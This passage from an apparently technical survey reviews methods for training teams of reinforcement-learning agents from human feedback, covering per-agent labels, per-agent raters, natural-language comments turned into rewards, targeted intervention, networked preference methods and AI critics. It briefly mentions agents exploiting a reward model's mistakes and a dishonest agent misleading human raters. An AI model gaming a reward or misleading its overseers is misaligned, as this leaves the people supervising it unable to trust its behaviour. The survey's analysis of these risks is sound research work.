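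| Separate / none | Untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Separate / none | True reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Separate / separate | Reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Separate / separate | Direct | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Central / central | Reward model | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Central / central | Direct | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Separate / central | Reward model | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
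| Separate / central | Direct | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on comparisons can come close to training on the true reward. This holds best for central models, which avoid most of the difficulty of coordinating separate agents. Separate agents trained on comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward on summaries and, with a reward model, came within six points of them on trips. But they got only about half as many function calls right. An untrained single model about as large as the separate agents combined got 47.5% of the function calls right, far more than the agents trained on comparisons, though it made more than twice as many calls as each of them.

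The reward model did better than direct optimisation in most comparisons between separate agents, but the two methods were about even for central models. The scores are averages over five runs, but the tests included only 16 coding problems and 22 trips, so small differences mean little.

### Why a comparator that sees everything taught separate agents badly

Separate agents that learned from a central comparator's examples wrote worse code than an untrained team, even though a central comparator can produce better-coordinated answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to differences between the comparator and the agents in the information they have and in what they are able to do.

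For example, a central comparator that knows the route ends in Denver on Tuesday can book a Denver restaurant for that evening. If the annotator prefers its plan, training pushes the restaurant agent towards that booking, but the agent can't see the route and so can't learn when the booking makes sense. The reward model makes this worse by learning to reward coordination that the agents can't reliably produce. The annotator judged complete attempts in every arrangement, so its wider view didn't cause the problem.

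A stronger comparator caused a similar problem even when it had no extra information. When comparators were four times the agents' size, the summary score fell from 86.3 to 66.5 with a reward model and from 92.9 to 71.8 with direct optimisation. The effect varied by task, and a much larger model from another family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised the code score under direct optimisation from 58.8 to 65.7. People who write model answers for a team could cause the same problem if their answers rely on knowledge or skill that the agents lack.

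It also mattered which behaviour the pairs covered. When Liu and colleagues collected all 80 pairs before training instead of 20 in each of four rounds, the code score under direct optimisation fell from 58.5 to 23.0. Collecting more pairs in advance didn't help, and one of the two agents ended up doing all the work. The untrained models rarely cooperated, so the annotator had few examples of cooperation to prefer.

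Errors in the reward model also limited which training methods worked. On summaries, methods that train a critic scored about 95 with the true reward but below 27 with the reward model, probably because the critic learned the reward model's mistakes and added its own. With a reward model, adding a third agent lowered the function-call score from 22.7 to 18.4, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to harder credit assignment, but raised the trip score from 70.5 to 72.6.

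### An annotator that follows a formula

These experiments used a simulated rater that always preferred the attempt with the higher score under a known reward function. For summaries, the function checked whether the detailed version was between 1.6 and 3.2 times as long as the short one, whether it used more than twice as many different words, how much vocabulary the two shared and whether they contained transition words. It didn't check whether either summary was faithful to the post, so a human rater might well reject a summary that scored highly. Two human raters might also disagree with each other.

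The program also used the known scores to decide which four pairs to keep from each round. Human raters who only say which attempt is better don't provide such scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model or a measure chosen by people could select the pairs instead, but mistakes in either would affect which comparisons the agents learn from. The number of comparisons is a smaller problem, since one person could judge 80 pairs.

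## Human feedback on individual agents

Someone watching the two storeroom robots can see that one spent the whole recording in the doorway, but they can't report this with a single label for the team. People can instead label each agent, judge only one agent, or write down what a particular agent should change.

### Marking agents as good or poor

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, tested individual marks on simulated boats. Five boats defend an island against five faster ones that head straight for it. A policy trained on the task reward alone defended the island in 85.3% of episodes, but the boats often broke rules a user might care about. Kim and colleagues chose three such rules: stay inside a circle, don't cross another boat's path dangerously, and take on one attacker each.

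The method has three steps, which the researchers ran separately for each rule:

1. A rater reviews an episode and marks each boat good or poor.
2. A reward model gives each boat a score $\hat r_i$, based on its own behaviour and that of the others. The program pairs every good boat with every poor one and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{good}} \;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{poor}} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

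3. The existing policy trains further. At the end of each episode, every boat receives its score, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, on top of the task reward.

If three boats are good and two are poor, the five marks produce six comparisons, each between a good boat and a poor one. If all five boats get the same mark, there are no comparisons, so the model learns nothing from an episode in which every boat fails.

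The table gives all results as percentages.

| | Stay in the circle | Avoid crossing | One attacker each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, team labels | 99.9 | 80.6 | 84.0 |
| Reward model's accuracy, agent labels | 99.9 | 99.3 | 94.7 |
| Preference satisfaction before training on the marks | 67.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
| Preference satisfaction after | 72.4 | 45.0 | 59.9 |
| Island defended before | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
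| Island defended after | 84.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 |

Agent labels helped most with the two rules that involve more than one boat. Leaving the circle is so easy to detect that team labels were enough. The boats' preference satisfaction rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, much less than the reward model's accuracy might suggest. Kim and colleagues dropped team labels before this stage because reward models trained on them were less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how much more agent labels improved the boats' behaviour than team labels would have. It also didn't include boats that trained for longer without labels, so extra practice may explain part of the rise in successful defences.

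When the weight $\lambda$ was 5 or less, the boats followed the rules more often and defended the island about as well as before. At 25 and above, they never defended it successfully under either of the two rules for which Kim and colleagues report results. A boat can stay in the circle without stopping anybody, and preference satisfaction for the circle rule kept rising as the defence collapsed. For the one-attacker rule, preference satisfaction rose at first and then fell. Kim and colleagues link this difference to the correlation between each rule's scores and task reward, which was −0.22 for the circle rule and +0.20 for the one-attacker rule.

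A script written by ChatGPT, not a person, marked the boats by applying each rule to the episode logs, and the same script measured preference satisfaction afterwards. Each reward model trained on 10,000 episodes of up to 300 seconds, which would take a person more than 800 hours to watch at normal speed. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong at random, the reward model's accuracy on the crossing rule fell only from 99.3% to 95.0%. The experiment shows that the method can learn a clear rule from marks, but anyone who can write a rule as a script can also add it to the reward directly. The experiment doesn't test the vaguer judgements for which human raters are more useful.

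### Comparing agents with one another

The loss turns the separate marks for each boat into comparisons between boats, which is reasonable for five identical boats with the same job. Dual-preference methods go further by using explicit comparisons between agents. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) combines comparisons of whole recordings with comparisons of what individual agents contributed. A language model supplies both kinds of label, and the method improved results in StarCraft battles where the ordinary reward was rare.

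According to Kou and colleagues, DPM ranks the agents' actions at every step. They calculate that comparing two recordings of $T$ steps with $N$ agents takes $2T \times N(N-1)/2$ labels. With five agents and 100 steps, one pair of recordings would need 2,000 labels. A person could not supply that many, though a language model might, at some cost.

The comparisons also make less sense when agents have different jobs. Suppose one agent sees which landmark is the target and can only send messages, while its partner can move but doesn't know the target. If the partner reaches the wrong landmark, a rater can check whether the message was right and whether the partner followed it, but there is no clear answer to which agent did better.

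Kou and colleagues avoid this by comparing each agent with itself. For every pair of recordings, the rater says which team did better and then, for each agent, which recording that agent did better in. With five agents, the rater gives five extra labels per pair, however long the recordings are.

A network trained on these labels scores every agent, and the scores set how strongly each agent's behaviour counts in training. In the preferred recording, the agents that did well get the most weight, so the policies move towards their behaviour. In the other recording, the weights are reversed so that the agents that did badly get the most, because training moves the policies away from that recording and should steer them away only from bad behaviour. Without this reversal, average returns fell in all four datasets tested, in one case from 11.3 to 7.9.

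On 17 of 24 StarCraft datasets, the method did better than every other method that learned from labels. On 19, it also beat a learner that had the true team reward, though sometimes by a tiny margin. The labels help explain this, because they contained information about individual agents that the team reward lacks. Kou and colleagues built the recordings by mixing agents of different skill, and their script labelled each agent according to the skill of the policy that controlled it. A human rater would have to judge that skill from the recording.

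### One rater for each agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, divide the work among several raters. Their method, MAGPIE, gives each agent its own rater, who could be a specialist in that agent's job. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and the program stores what they did.
2. At intervals, each rater compares 300 pairs of short recordings, between 3 and 20 steps long, and picks the one in which their agent contributed more to the common goal.
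3. The program trains a separate reward model $\hat r^i$ on each rater's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each model takes in the whole state and all the agents' actions, because an agent's contribution depends on what the others do.
4. The program adds the models together,

$$\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r^i(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

and trains the team on the total with QMIX, a standard method for agents with a common reward.

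The last step loses some of the information the raters provided. They judged the agents separately, but QMIX receives a single number and has to estimate each agent's contribution again. The advantage is that each agent's training takes into account its effect on the others.

Mu and colleagues give a theoretical argument that separate judgements can lead to a Nash equilibrium. They consider a process that changes one agent's policy at a time and keeps the change only if that agent's rater prefers the result. If raters prefer exactly those changes that raise the team's return, the return rises with every change kept, so with a finite number of possible policies the process must eventually stop. Then no agent can improve the team's return by changing alone, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

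This procedure would need endless recordings and a question about every possible policy, so Mu and colleagues prove a second result for the method they actually use. If the reward models are perfect and the team maximises their sum, the outcome is again an equilibrium. With imperfect models, one agent could still gain up to

$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in any agent's reward model. For three agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01 per step, the bound is 6. Four times as many comparisons would halve it.

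An equilibrium can also be worse for both agents than another outcome. If both agents in the Stag Hunt are foraging, neither rater would want their agent to start hunting alone, so the one-at-a-time procedure stops there. Maximising the sum would lead both agents to hunt, which is better, but a learning program may not reach the maximum.

### Does what a rater prefers always help the team?

Both proofs assume that a rater prefers a change in their agent exactly when the change helps the team. A simulated phone factory, one of Mu and colleagues' tests, is a good case for examining this assumption. Three agents each run one station in a production line and choose a low, medium or high speed. Faster work uses more energy, and parts overflow a station's buffer if they arrive faster than the station can handle them.

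Suppose the first station speeds up. Its own score rises by 3, but parts pile up at the second station, whose score falls by 4. A rater who watches only the first station prefers the faster speed, although the team's total score falls by 1. This violates the assumption, so the proofs no longer apply. The sum of the reward models still favors the original speed, but only if the second station's rater notices the pile-up and the two models use the same scale.

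The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't ensure a common scale, because it infers the size of a difference from how consistently the rater chooses. If a rater picks the better of two recordings 95% of the time, the estimated gap between them is 2.9. If another rater does so 73% of the time for an equally important difference, the estimated gap is 1.0. In the factory, if the first rater's scale were three times the second's, the 3 would become 9, and the total would rise by 5 when the parts pile up. Mu and colleagues' finite-data proof avoids this problem by assuming that every agent's model has the same scale.

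The method includes a safeguard for conflicts. When a rater prefers one recording but the models' outputs for it sum to a lower total, a penalty adjusts the models until the total agrees with the rater. This helps if the models are wrong, but if the conflict is real, as in the factory example, it pushes the total in the wrong direction. Removing the penalty made little difference in the experiment, apart from slight instability late in training.

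The experiments couldn't measure how much conflict matters, because the raters were rules that already included effects on the team. For instance, the rule for the first station counted phones finished by the whole line and subtracted points for overflow at the second station. Human specialists could apply the same rule, but they would have to watch more than their own agent, so using separate raters would save less effort than intended.

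With these rules, MAGPIE performed nearly as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, both in the factory and in three small navigation and communication games. It also did better than two methods that learn from team labels, but that comparison favours MAGPIE because Mu and colleagues gave the other two methods a random team label whenever the individual raters disagreed about a pair. The random labels were meant to imitate an overloaded human rater, but a real person might well have weighed the disagreement and chosen sensibly.

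Agents with separate interests need a different approach, because what is good for one may be bad for another. Nika and colleagues use labels that record each agent's own preference, and their algorithms never add the rewards together, so the labels don't have to agree with any common goal.

### Turning comments into rewards

A mark or comparison shows which agent did badly but not what it should have done. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M³HF*, let people explain in ordinary language. They tested the method mainly in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where three agents must chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. The agents don't know the recipe, and each sees only a small area around itself. Training stops at intervals for a round of feedback:

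1. A person watches a video of the agents and writes a comment.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for everyone. Its prompt lists the colour of each chef, so it can tell whom the person means.
3. For each agent, the language model chooses a reward template and fills in the details. Templates can reward an agent for getting closer to something, taking a certain action or bringing an object into a certain state.
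4. The program adds the new term to that agent's reward, and training resumes.

For example, one comment said that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The language model turned this into

$$R(s,a) = -\lVert \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \rVert.$$

A chef three squares across and four squares up from the onion gets a reward of −5 for that step, and 0 when it reaches the onion. The formula is easier to check than a reward model, but it misses part of what the person meant, because it keeps rewarding the chef for staying near the onion after fetching it. A later comment may have to correct this.

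Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and the terms from all the comments so far. When a new term arrives, the program multiplies the older weights by a decay factor, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the only existing term is the task reward, with weight 1, and the decay factor is 0.9. The first comment enters with weight 1/2 and the task reward drops to 0.9. After rescaling, the comment has weight 0.36 and the task reward 0.64. A second comment would reduce the task reward's weight to 0.44. The program then raises the newest term's weight by a fixed amount if the agents' score on the original task reward improved, and lowers it otherwise.

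### Results in the kitchen

Wang and colleagues tested agents in three kitchen layouts with two recipes, using three random seeds for each combination and at most five rounds of feedback over about 25,000 episodes. Agents that received human comments did better than agents trained with three other methods in all six combinations. They also did better on most measures in a five-a-side football game, where people gave advice such as running into space. The paper doesn't report who wrote the comments or how many people took part, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on the commenter.

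The researchers then tested the method with parts of it removed in one of the harder kitchens, where a partition separates the agents and the salad needs three vegetables.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments turned into rewards without first sorting them by agent | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Sorted comments, weights not adjusted by results | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
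| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

The low score for comments at the start makes sense, because people can't correct mistakes the agents haven't made yet. Sorting comments by agent and adjusting the weights both seem to help.

Another table in the same paper gives the full method a score of 164.8 ± 1.2 on what appears to be the same task, with the same layout and recipe. This higher score comes from iteration 400 of 1,000 training iterations. The paper doesn't state when the researchers measured the 102.7 or explain the difference. They may have averaged over a longer period or used separate runs. The paper's two descriptions of the game also give different penalties for delivering the wrong food, 50 and 5, so the settings may have changed between experiments.

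The discrepancy matters because the best competing method in the second table, which used a handwritten reward for picking up or chopping ingredients, reached 94.9 ± 10.7 by the end of training. Human comments have a large advantage over it if the right figure is 164.8, but hardly any if it is 102.7. The comparisons within the first table are more reliable, provided that all four scores come from the same conditions.

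Wang and colleagues also replaced the person with a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received one frame of the video per second. Its feedback brought little benefit. A person had pointed out that the agents used the wrong ingredient and needed to cut and mix the food before serving it. The model's feedback was similar in style but recommended things like better coordination, which is hard to turn into a reward for any particular agent. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

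### Why protection against bad advice needs a known task reward

To test poor feedback, Wang and colleagues falsely told the agents at every round that they had made the salads successfully and had nothing to improve. These agents performed slightly worse than those trained without comments. The result is reassuring, but the test was mild because empty praise doesn't direct the agents to do anything. A comment that sent all three chefs to the wrong counter could do more damage.

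The paper also proves that the team keeps the gains from helpful comments and loses a bounded amount from unhelpful ones. The bound is loose. At the discount factor used in the experiments, it allows a bad first comment to cause a loss of about two thirds of the largest possible return.

The larger limitation is that the program detects bad advice only by its effect on the original task reward. So someone must already have written a reward that measures success correctly, even if it is too sparse for the agents to learn from easily. Overcooked has such a reward, since delivering the right salad earns 200. But when people give feedback for the very reason that nobody can define success, no such reward exists. Suppose a person tells one chef to stop blocking the others, and this makes deliveries slightly slower. The program would treat the comment as bad advice and reduce its weight, even if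 the person considered the slower service worthwhile.

The check can also give credit to bad advice, because the chefs share the task reward. If good advice to one chef raises the team's score more than bad advice to another lowers it, the program increases the weight of both.

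## Guiding one agent or neighbourhood and letting the effect spread

Labelling or commenting on every agent takes more work as a group grows. A person could instead guide one agent, or judge a few that work close together, and rely on the agents' effects on one another to change the rest. For example, if one car learns to yield at a busy junction, the cars around it can learn to go first without instruction. Research on this is at an early stage. Mattson (2026) notes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that most work on learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences has involved single agents.

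### Which choices depend on which

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one agent an extra goal and leave the other agents' rewards unchanged. To analyse when this could work, they draw the game as a multi-agent influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, chance event and agent's payoff. Arrows show what each agent knows when it decides and what affects its payoff.

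A second drawing, the relevance graph, shows only the decisions. It has an arrow from decision X to decision Y if choosing well at Y requires knowing how X will be made. If the arrows form no loop, the agents can settle their decisions one at a time, starting with those that influence the others. Otherwise, agents that learn separately may make incompatible choices.

One of the paper's examples is a warehouse that two companies share. Each company's robots can either save space or move items quickly, with these payoffs for A and B:

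| | B saves space | B moves quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A moves quickly** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each company's best choice depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop. As in the Stag Hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both companies to save space, and also for both to move quickly. Two separate learners could settle on the worse equilibrium.

Suppose A now gets a bonus of 3 for saving space. If B saves space, A earns 12 by saving space and 6 by moving quickly. If B moves quickly, A earns 6 by saving space and 5 by moving quickly. A therefore saves space whatever B does. B then earns 9 by saving space and 6 by moving quickly, so it saves space too, although its own rewards haven't changed. With the bonus, only B's best choice still depends on what the other agent does.

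A bonus of 1 would not be enough, because A would still prefer to move quickly whenever B did (5 against 4). The relevance graph shows that one decision depends on another but not how strongly, so a designer can't use it to work out how large the bonus must be.

### How the chosen agent pursues two goals

In the full method, the chosen agent maximises $U_{\text{task}} + U_{\text{extra}}$, while every other agent maximises $U_{\text{task}}$ alone. The chosen agent also has a small network, the pre-policy module, which takes in the agent's observation and its latest score on the extra goal and feeds its output into the network that estimates values. The other agents receive no message about the extra goal. They adapt to the chosen agent's behaviour through ordinary learning, so the effect spreads without feedback between agents.

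Liu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a best intervention, one that makes the desired outcome at least as likely as any other would. Doing nothing counts as an intervention in this proof, so the best intervention may be no improvement over doing nothing. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the best intervention.

They tested the method in two environments. In a navigation task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the chosen agent earned extra reward for approaching a particular landmark. The other was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Good human teams rely on conventions that make hints and discards easier to interpret. In the main two-player test, the chosen agent learned a convention called "5 Save". The agent lost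 a point if it hinted at something else while its partner held a 5 that nobody had hinted at. There is only one 5 of each colour, so discarding one by mistake lowers the best possible score.

The comparisons, with five random seeds each, separate several possible causes of improvement:

- **Ordinary training.** With the extra goal and the module, independent learners completed the navigation task about as well as agents with centralised training. In Hanabi, they matched or beat centrally trained agents.
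- **Extra reward without the module.** The chosen agent still learned its extra goal, but the team did worse at the main task.
- **Guidance for every agent.** Two-player teams did about as well at the main task, but each agent followed the convention less closely than a single chosen agent did. In four-player Hanabi, guiding one agent led to much higher scores than guiding all four.
- **Rewards for every agent, with no convention.** Guiding one agent also led to better task performance than two existing methods of this kind, LIIR and LAIES. LAIES ran without the component that needs the agents' joint actions.

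The guided team did much better than ordinary agents with separate networks, but often only about as well as ordinary agents that shared one set of network parameters. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from making up for the lack of parameter sharing.

The extra goal didn't have to be necessary for the task. The team improved even when the chosen agent favoured an arbitrary landmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent becoming more predictable, which made it easier for its teammates to divide up the other two landmarks.

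### When the effect does not spread

The theory assumes that the extra goal doesn't conflict with the main task and that the group has several equally good equilibria. It also assumes that the designer knows the influence diagram, which is hard to draw for a realistic system.

The same approach would fail in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a bonus of 3 would make one agent cooperate whatever the other did. The other would still earn 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so it would defect and leave its partner with nothing from the task. Guiding one agent can help a group choose among equilibria, but it can't make others cooperate when they gain by exploiting the guided agent. The experiments avoided this problem because all the agents shared the task reward.

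The choice of agent also matters. In another navigation test, one agent moved five times as fast as its two teammates. Guiding one of the slower agents helped the team slightly more than guiding the fast one, perhaps because the two slow agents had the most trouble coordinating. The researchers picked the guided agent by hand in every test and left finding a general rule to future work.

In Hanabi, Liu and colleagues added errors to what agents believed about the cards. The guided team kept its advantage when the errors were present in both training and testing, but lost it when they appeared only in testing, even though these errors were only a tenth as large. A convention that agents learn without noise may therefore fail when noise is introduced.

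No people took part in these experiments. The researchers wrote each extra goal as a formula, including the Hanabi conventions, which they took from human play. A person who can't write the formula could presumably label the chosen agent's behaviour instead, but a reward model trained on those labels would have errors that the experiments didn't include.

### Comparing short recordings of a neighbourhood

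In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people guide every agent, but each rater watches only a small part of the network. Traffic lights are a natural application because a rater could judge whether traffic flows well around a few neighbouring junctions without watching the whole city.

An agent's neighbourhood includes everyone within $\kappa$ links of it. Each round of training has four steps:

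1. Every agent $i$ draws a random vector $v_i$, with one number for each of its policy parameters. Adding $\mu v_i$ to its parameters $\theta_i$, where $\mu$ is a small constant, gives a slightly altered policy.
2. The whole group acts for $H$ steps with its current policies, then starts again and acts with the altered ones. It repeats this $K$ times.
3. For each repetition, agent $i$ collects the two recordings of its neighbourhood and shows them to $M$ raters. The share who prefer the altered version is $\hat p_{i,k}$.
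4. The agent estimates its policy gradient as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{K\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma^{-1}(\hat p_{i,k})\, v_i$$

and moves its parameters by $\alpha \hat g_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns the share of votes back into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is $\ln\big(\hat p/(1-\hat p)\big)$. This would be infinite for a unanimous vote, so the program keeps $\hat p$ slightly away from 0 and 1.

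Suppose 73% of raters prefer the altered version, which implies a difference of about 1. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the random number for some parameter was 0.5, the estimate for that parameter is 1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.5. If 27% had preferred the altered version, the parameter would have fallen by 0.5.

Nobody has to trace which action made the difference, but the credit assignment problem remains. All the agents change their policies at once, so an agent's neighbourhood may look better because of a neighbour's change rather than its own. These errors cancel out over many rounds because the random vectors are independent. Repetitions within a round all use the same vectors, so adding more reduces the effect of chance events in the environment but doesn't remove these errors.

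### What the raters do not see

A rater who watches only a neighbourhood for $H$ steps misses later effects and effects on distant agents. Dai and colleagues assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of its immediate neighbours. An action's effects can therefore travel at most one link per step, and discounting gives later effects less weight.

The resulting error in agent $i$'s gradient is at most

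$$\frac{BR\,\big[(H+1)\gamma^H + 2\gamma^{\kappa+1}\big]}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward per step and $B$ limits how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability can change with the parameters. Longer recordings shrink the term with $H$, and wider neighbourhoods shrink the term with $\kappa$.

This bound shows how the error falls, but it is too loose to guarantee much. In the paper's main experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.9, $H$ was 20 and $\kappa$ was 1, so the bound is about 417$BR$, while the true gradient can't be larger than 100$BR$ under the same assumptions. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that maximum would take recordings of about 70 steps and neighbourhoods that reach 34 links in every direction.

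In that experiment, four agents in a chain had to reach the same square on a five-by-five grid. They performed close to the best possible, and better than both a centralised version of direct preference optimisation and a networked method with access to the true rewards. But the task was a mild test of whether distant agents can be ignored, because the agents hardly affected one another. An agent had up to a 10% chance of being pushed off course, and this fell to 2% as its neighbours reached the goal.

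In a harder test, 20 predators hunted ten prey on an eight-by-eight grid. The method again did better than the two alternatives, and widening the neighbourhoods improved its results. The predators' places in the communication chain were unrelated to their positions on the grid, so two predators chasing the same prey might not have been neighbours. A wider neighbourhood was more likely to include both.

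### Two million answers for one update

The method needs far more human judgement than anyone could collect. With four agents, 500 repetitions and 1,000 raters for each pair of recordings, one update takes

$$4 \times 500 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

answers. At ten seconds each, that would be more than 5,500 hours of work. The larger experiment used 100 repetitions and 200 raters, which still comes to 400,000 answers per update for 20 agents. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a few hours of feedback were often enough to train an agent completely.

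The experiment uses so many raters because the method requires an estimate of how much better one recording is, and a single vote shows only which is better. With 1,000 votes, a true difference of 1 can be estimated to within about 0.07, which makes the experiment close to one in which the agents observe their neighbourhood's total reward. The experiment also assumes that every rater applies the same standard. If 73% of people prefer a recording because they value speed and the rest value safety, the share measures how common each opinion is, not the size of the improvement.

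Better policies require even more answers. According to the paper's convergence result, halving the permitted error (the average squared size of the remaining gradient) takes about twice as many updates, four times as many repetitions and slightly more than four times as many raters, so the total number of answers rises at least 32-fold. Fewer answers may be enough in practice, because using fewer raters worsened results only modestly in the four-agent experiment.

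Dai and colleagues describe simulations with known reward functions and don't mention recruiting raters. They suggest a trained preference model could answer in place of people. That would make the number of answers manageable, but bring back the learned model of human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

In this method, agents send their neighbours only states and actions, whereas in the networked method described earlier they sent the parameters of their critics, and thus their estimates of value. Human judgement replaces both the rewards and the value estimates. The raters see a neighbourhood only through what its members report, so a faulty or dishonest agent could mislead the people judging its neighbours.

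### When the person is also a teammate

In the methods above, people would stay outside the group, but a person who works alongside an agent can influence it by acting as well as by judging its behaviour. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) studied a human-agent pair in which only the human knows the team's reward. The agent learns the reward by asking the human to compare recordings of the two of them.

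In three driving tasks, the agent had to overtake the human's car in the way the human preferred. In the other five tasks, the human and the agent each controlled some of the joints of one simulated body. In the walker task, for example, the human moved the right leg and the agent moved the left.

The researchers adapted three existing methods for learning from comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and varied what the agent knew about its partner:

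- **One human policy, always available.** All three methods reached the best returns. The human's behaviour was fixed, so the agent faced what was effectively a single-agent problem.
- **Human actions available for only part of training.** The agent had them for the first half of training in the driving tasks and the first tenth in one of the body tasks. After that, random actions took their place, and performance fell sharply.
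- **No human actions.** Performance was much worse than with full access.
- **Three human policies.** The agent always had access to the human's actions, but the human used one of three policies in each episode. Performance fell again, most of all in the body task.

The number of comparisons was realistic, at most 800 for the driving tasks and 1,400 for the body tasks. Acting was the larger burden: with full access, the human had to act for a million steps in the body task that the researchers tested most closely.

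Random actions were also a harsh substitute for a human partner, because an agent learning to move a walker's left leg can't learn much while the right leg moves at random. Bhambri and colleagues propose that agents learn a model of the human's behaviour, for instance by imitation, but they didn't test this.

The program picked one of the partner's three policies at random for each episode, so the agent had to learn to work with all of them. This may explain why the partner's flexibility did not make the task easier. A person who noticed the agent's habits and chose the policy that suited them might have helped.

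Programs generated both the human's actions and the comparisons. The researchers trained a controller for both partners on the true reward and used its commands for the human's part. A script then marked the recording with the higher reward as preferred. In contrast, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had real people play with AI teammates and report how much they liked, trusted and could predict them. It looked for measures of an agent's behaviour that predict these opinions, which complements methods that train agents on people's answers.

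### Real people and two independent learners

Real people did help train agents in an experiment by Verma and Acar (2022), described in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*. Two independent learners each controlled a cannon in a video game and had to shoot down spaceships. A ship took 160 hits to destroy, which was nearly impossible for one cannon. If agent $i$ landed a share $c_i$ of the hits on a ship, its reward was

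$$20\, c_i\,\big(1 - |c_1 - c_2|\big).$$

With 80 hits each, both agents got 10. With 120 hits for one and 40 for the other, they got 7.5 and 2.5, so even the agent that did more of the shooting would have been better off sharing the work equally.

A volunteer watched the game and pressed a key when the two agents seemed to be cooperating. Each key press added 1 to the game's reward. The volunteer judged the pair's coordination rather than each agent's contribution, and gave feedback for at most the first 60 of 150 games. After that, the agents continued learning from the game and each other.

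Because people react slowly, Verma and Acar slowed the game down and slowed it further after the first key press. They also added a 1.5-second pause after each ship was destroyed, because the volunteer tended to hold the key too long. The volunteer could also take breaks.

Feedback during the first 10 or 20 games made little difference, but feedback for 30 or more improved the agents' results. With 60 games of feedback, they earned almost twice as much reward on average as agents without any. All six amounts of feedback came from one session. The researchers saved the agents after every ten games and continued training each saved pair without feedback. This spared the volunteer a lot of work, but the whole comparison depends on one person's judgement in one run.

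In a separate test, two volunteers played the game together without talking, and the agents learned from recordings of their play. Agents trained on equal amounts of data from the recordings and their own games did modestly better than agents trained only on their own games. Agents trained only on the recordings failed to cooperate at all. Verma and Acar suggest that the recordings covered too few situations, so these agents hadn't learned how to respond when their own play led to situations the volunteers never reached.

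## Critics trained on human judgement, and critics that help humans judge

Some of the methods for guiding a group of agents needed far more human judgement than people could supply. A critic agent can help people use their limited judgement more effectively. They can train the critic on their judgements and let it give the feedback, which saves labour. Or they can read the critic's objections and then decide for themselves, which may help with work that is hard to assess alone.

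### Teaching a critic what people want

Handing the feedback over to a critic usually takes five steps:

1. People set the standard, by comparing or rating examples or by writing down criteria.
2. The critic trains on their labels, or a language model receives the criteria in its prompt.
3. Other agents attempt tasks, and the critic judges every attempt.
4. The training program turns the verdicts into rewards and updates the agents.
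5. People check a sample of the verdicts and correct the critic.

Designers can skip the last step, but Christiano and colleagues found that agents exploit the mistakes of a reward model that stops learning from people. (Some critics need no human judgement in the first place. In Zhang, Fu and colleagues' *AgentV-RL* (2026), for example, a critic trains on maths problems with known answers.)

The best-known use of written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and these choices train a reward model as human comparisons would. Training on a model's judgements is known more generally as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

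A more detailed approach gives each task its own list of criteria. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe how a list becomes a reward. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for faults. A language model, the verifier, outputs $V_j = 1$ if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

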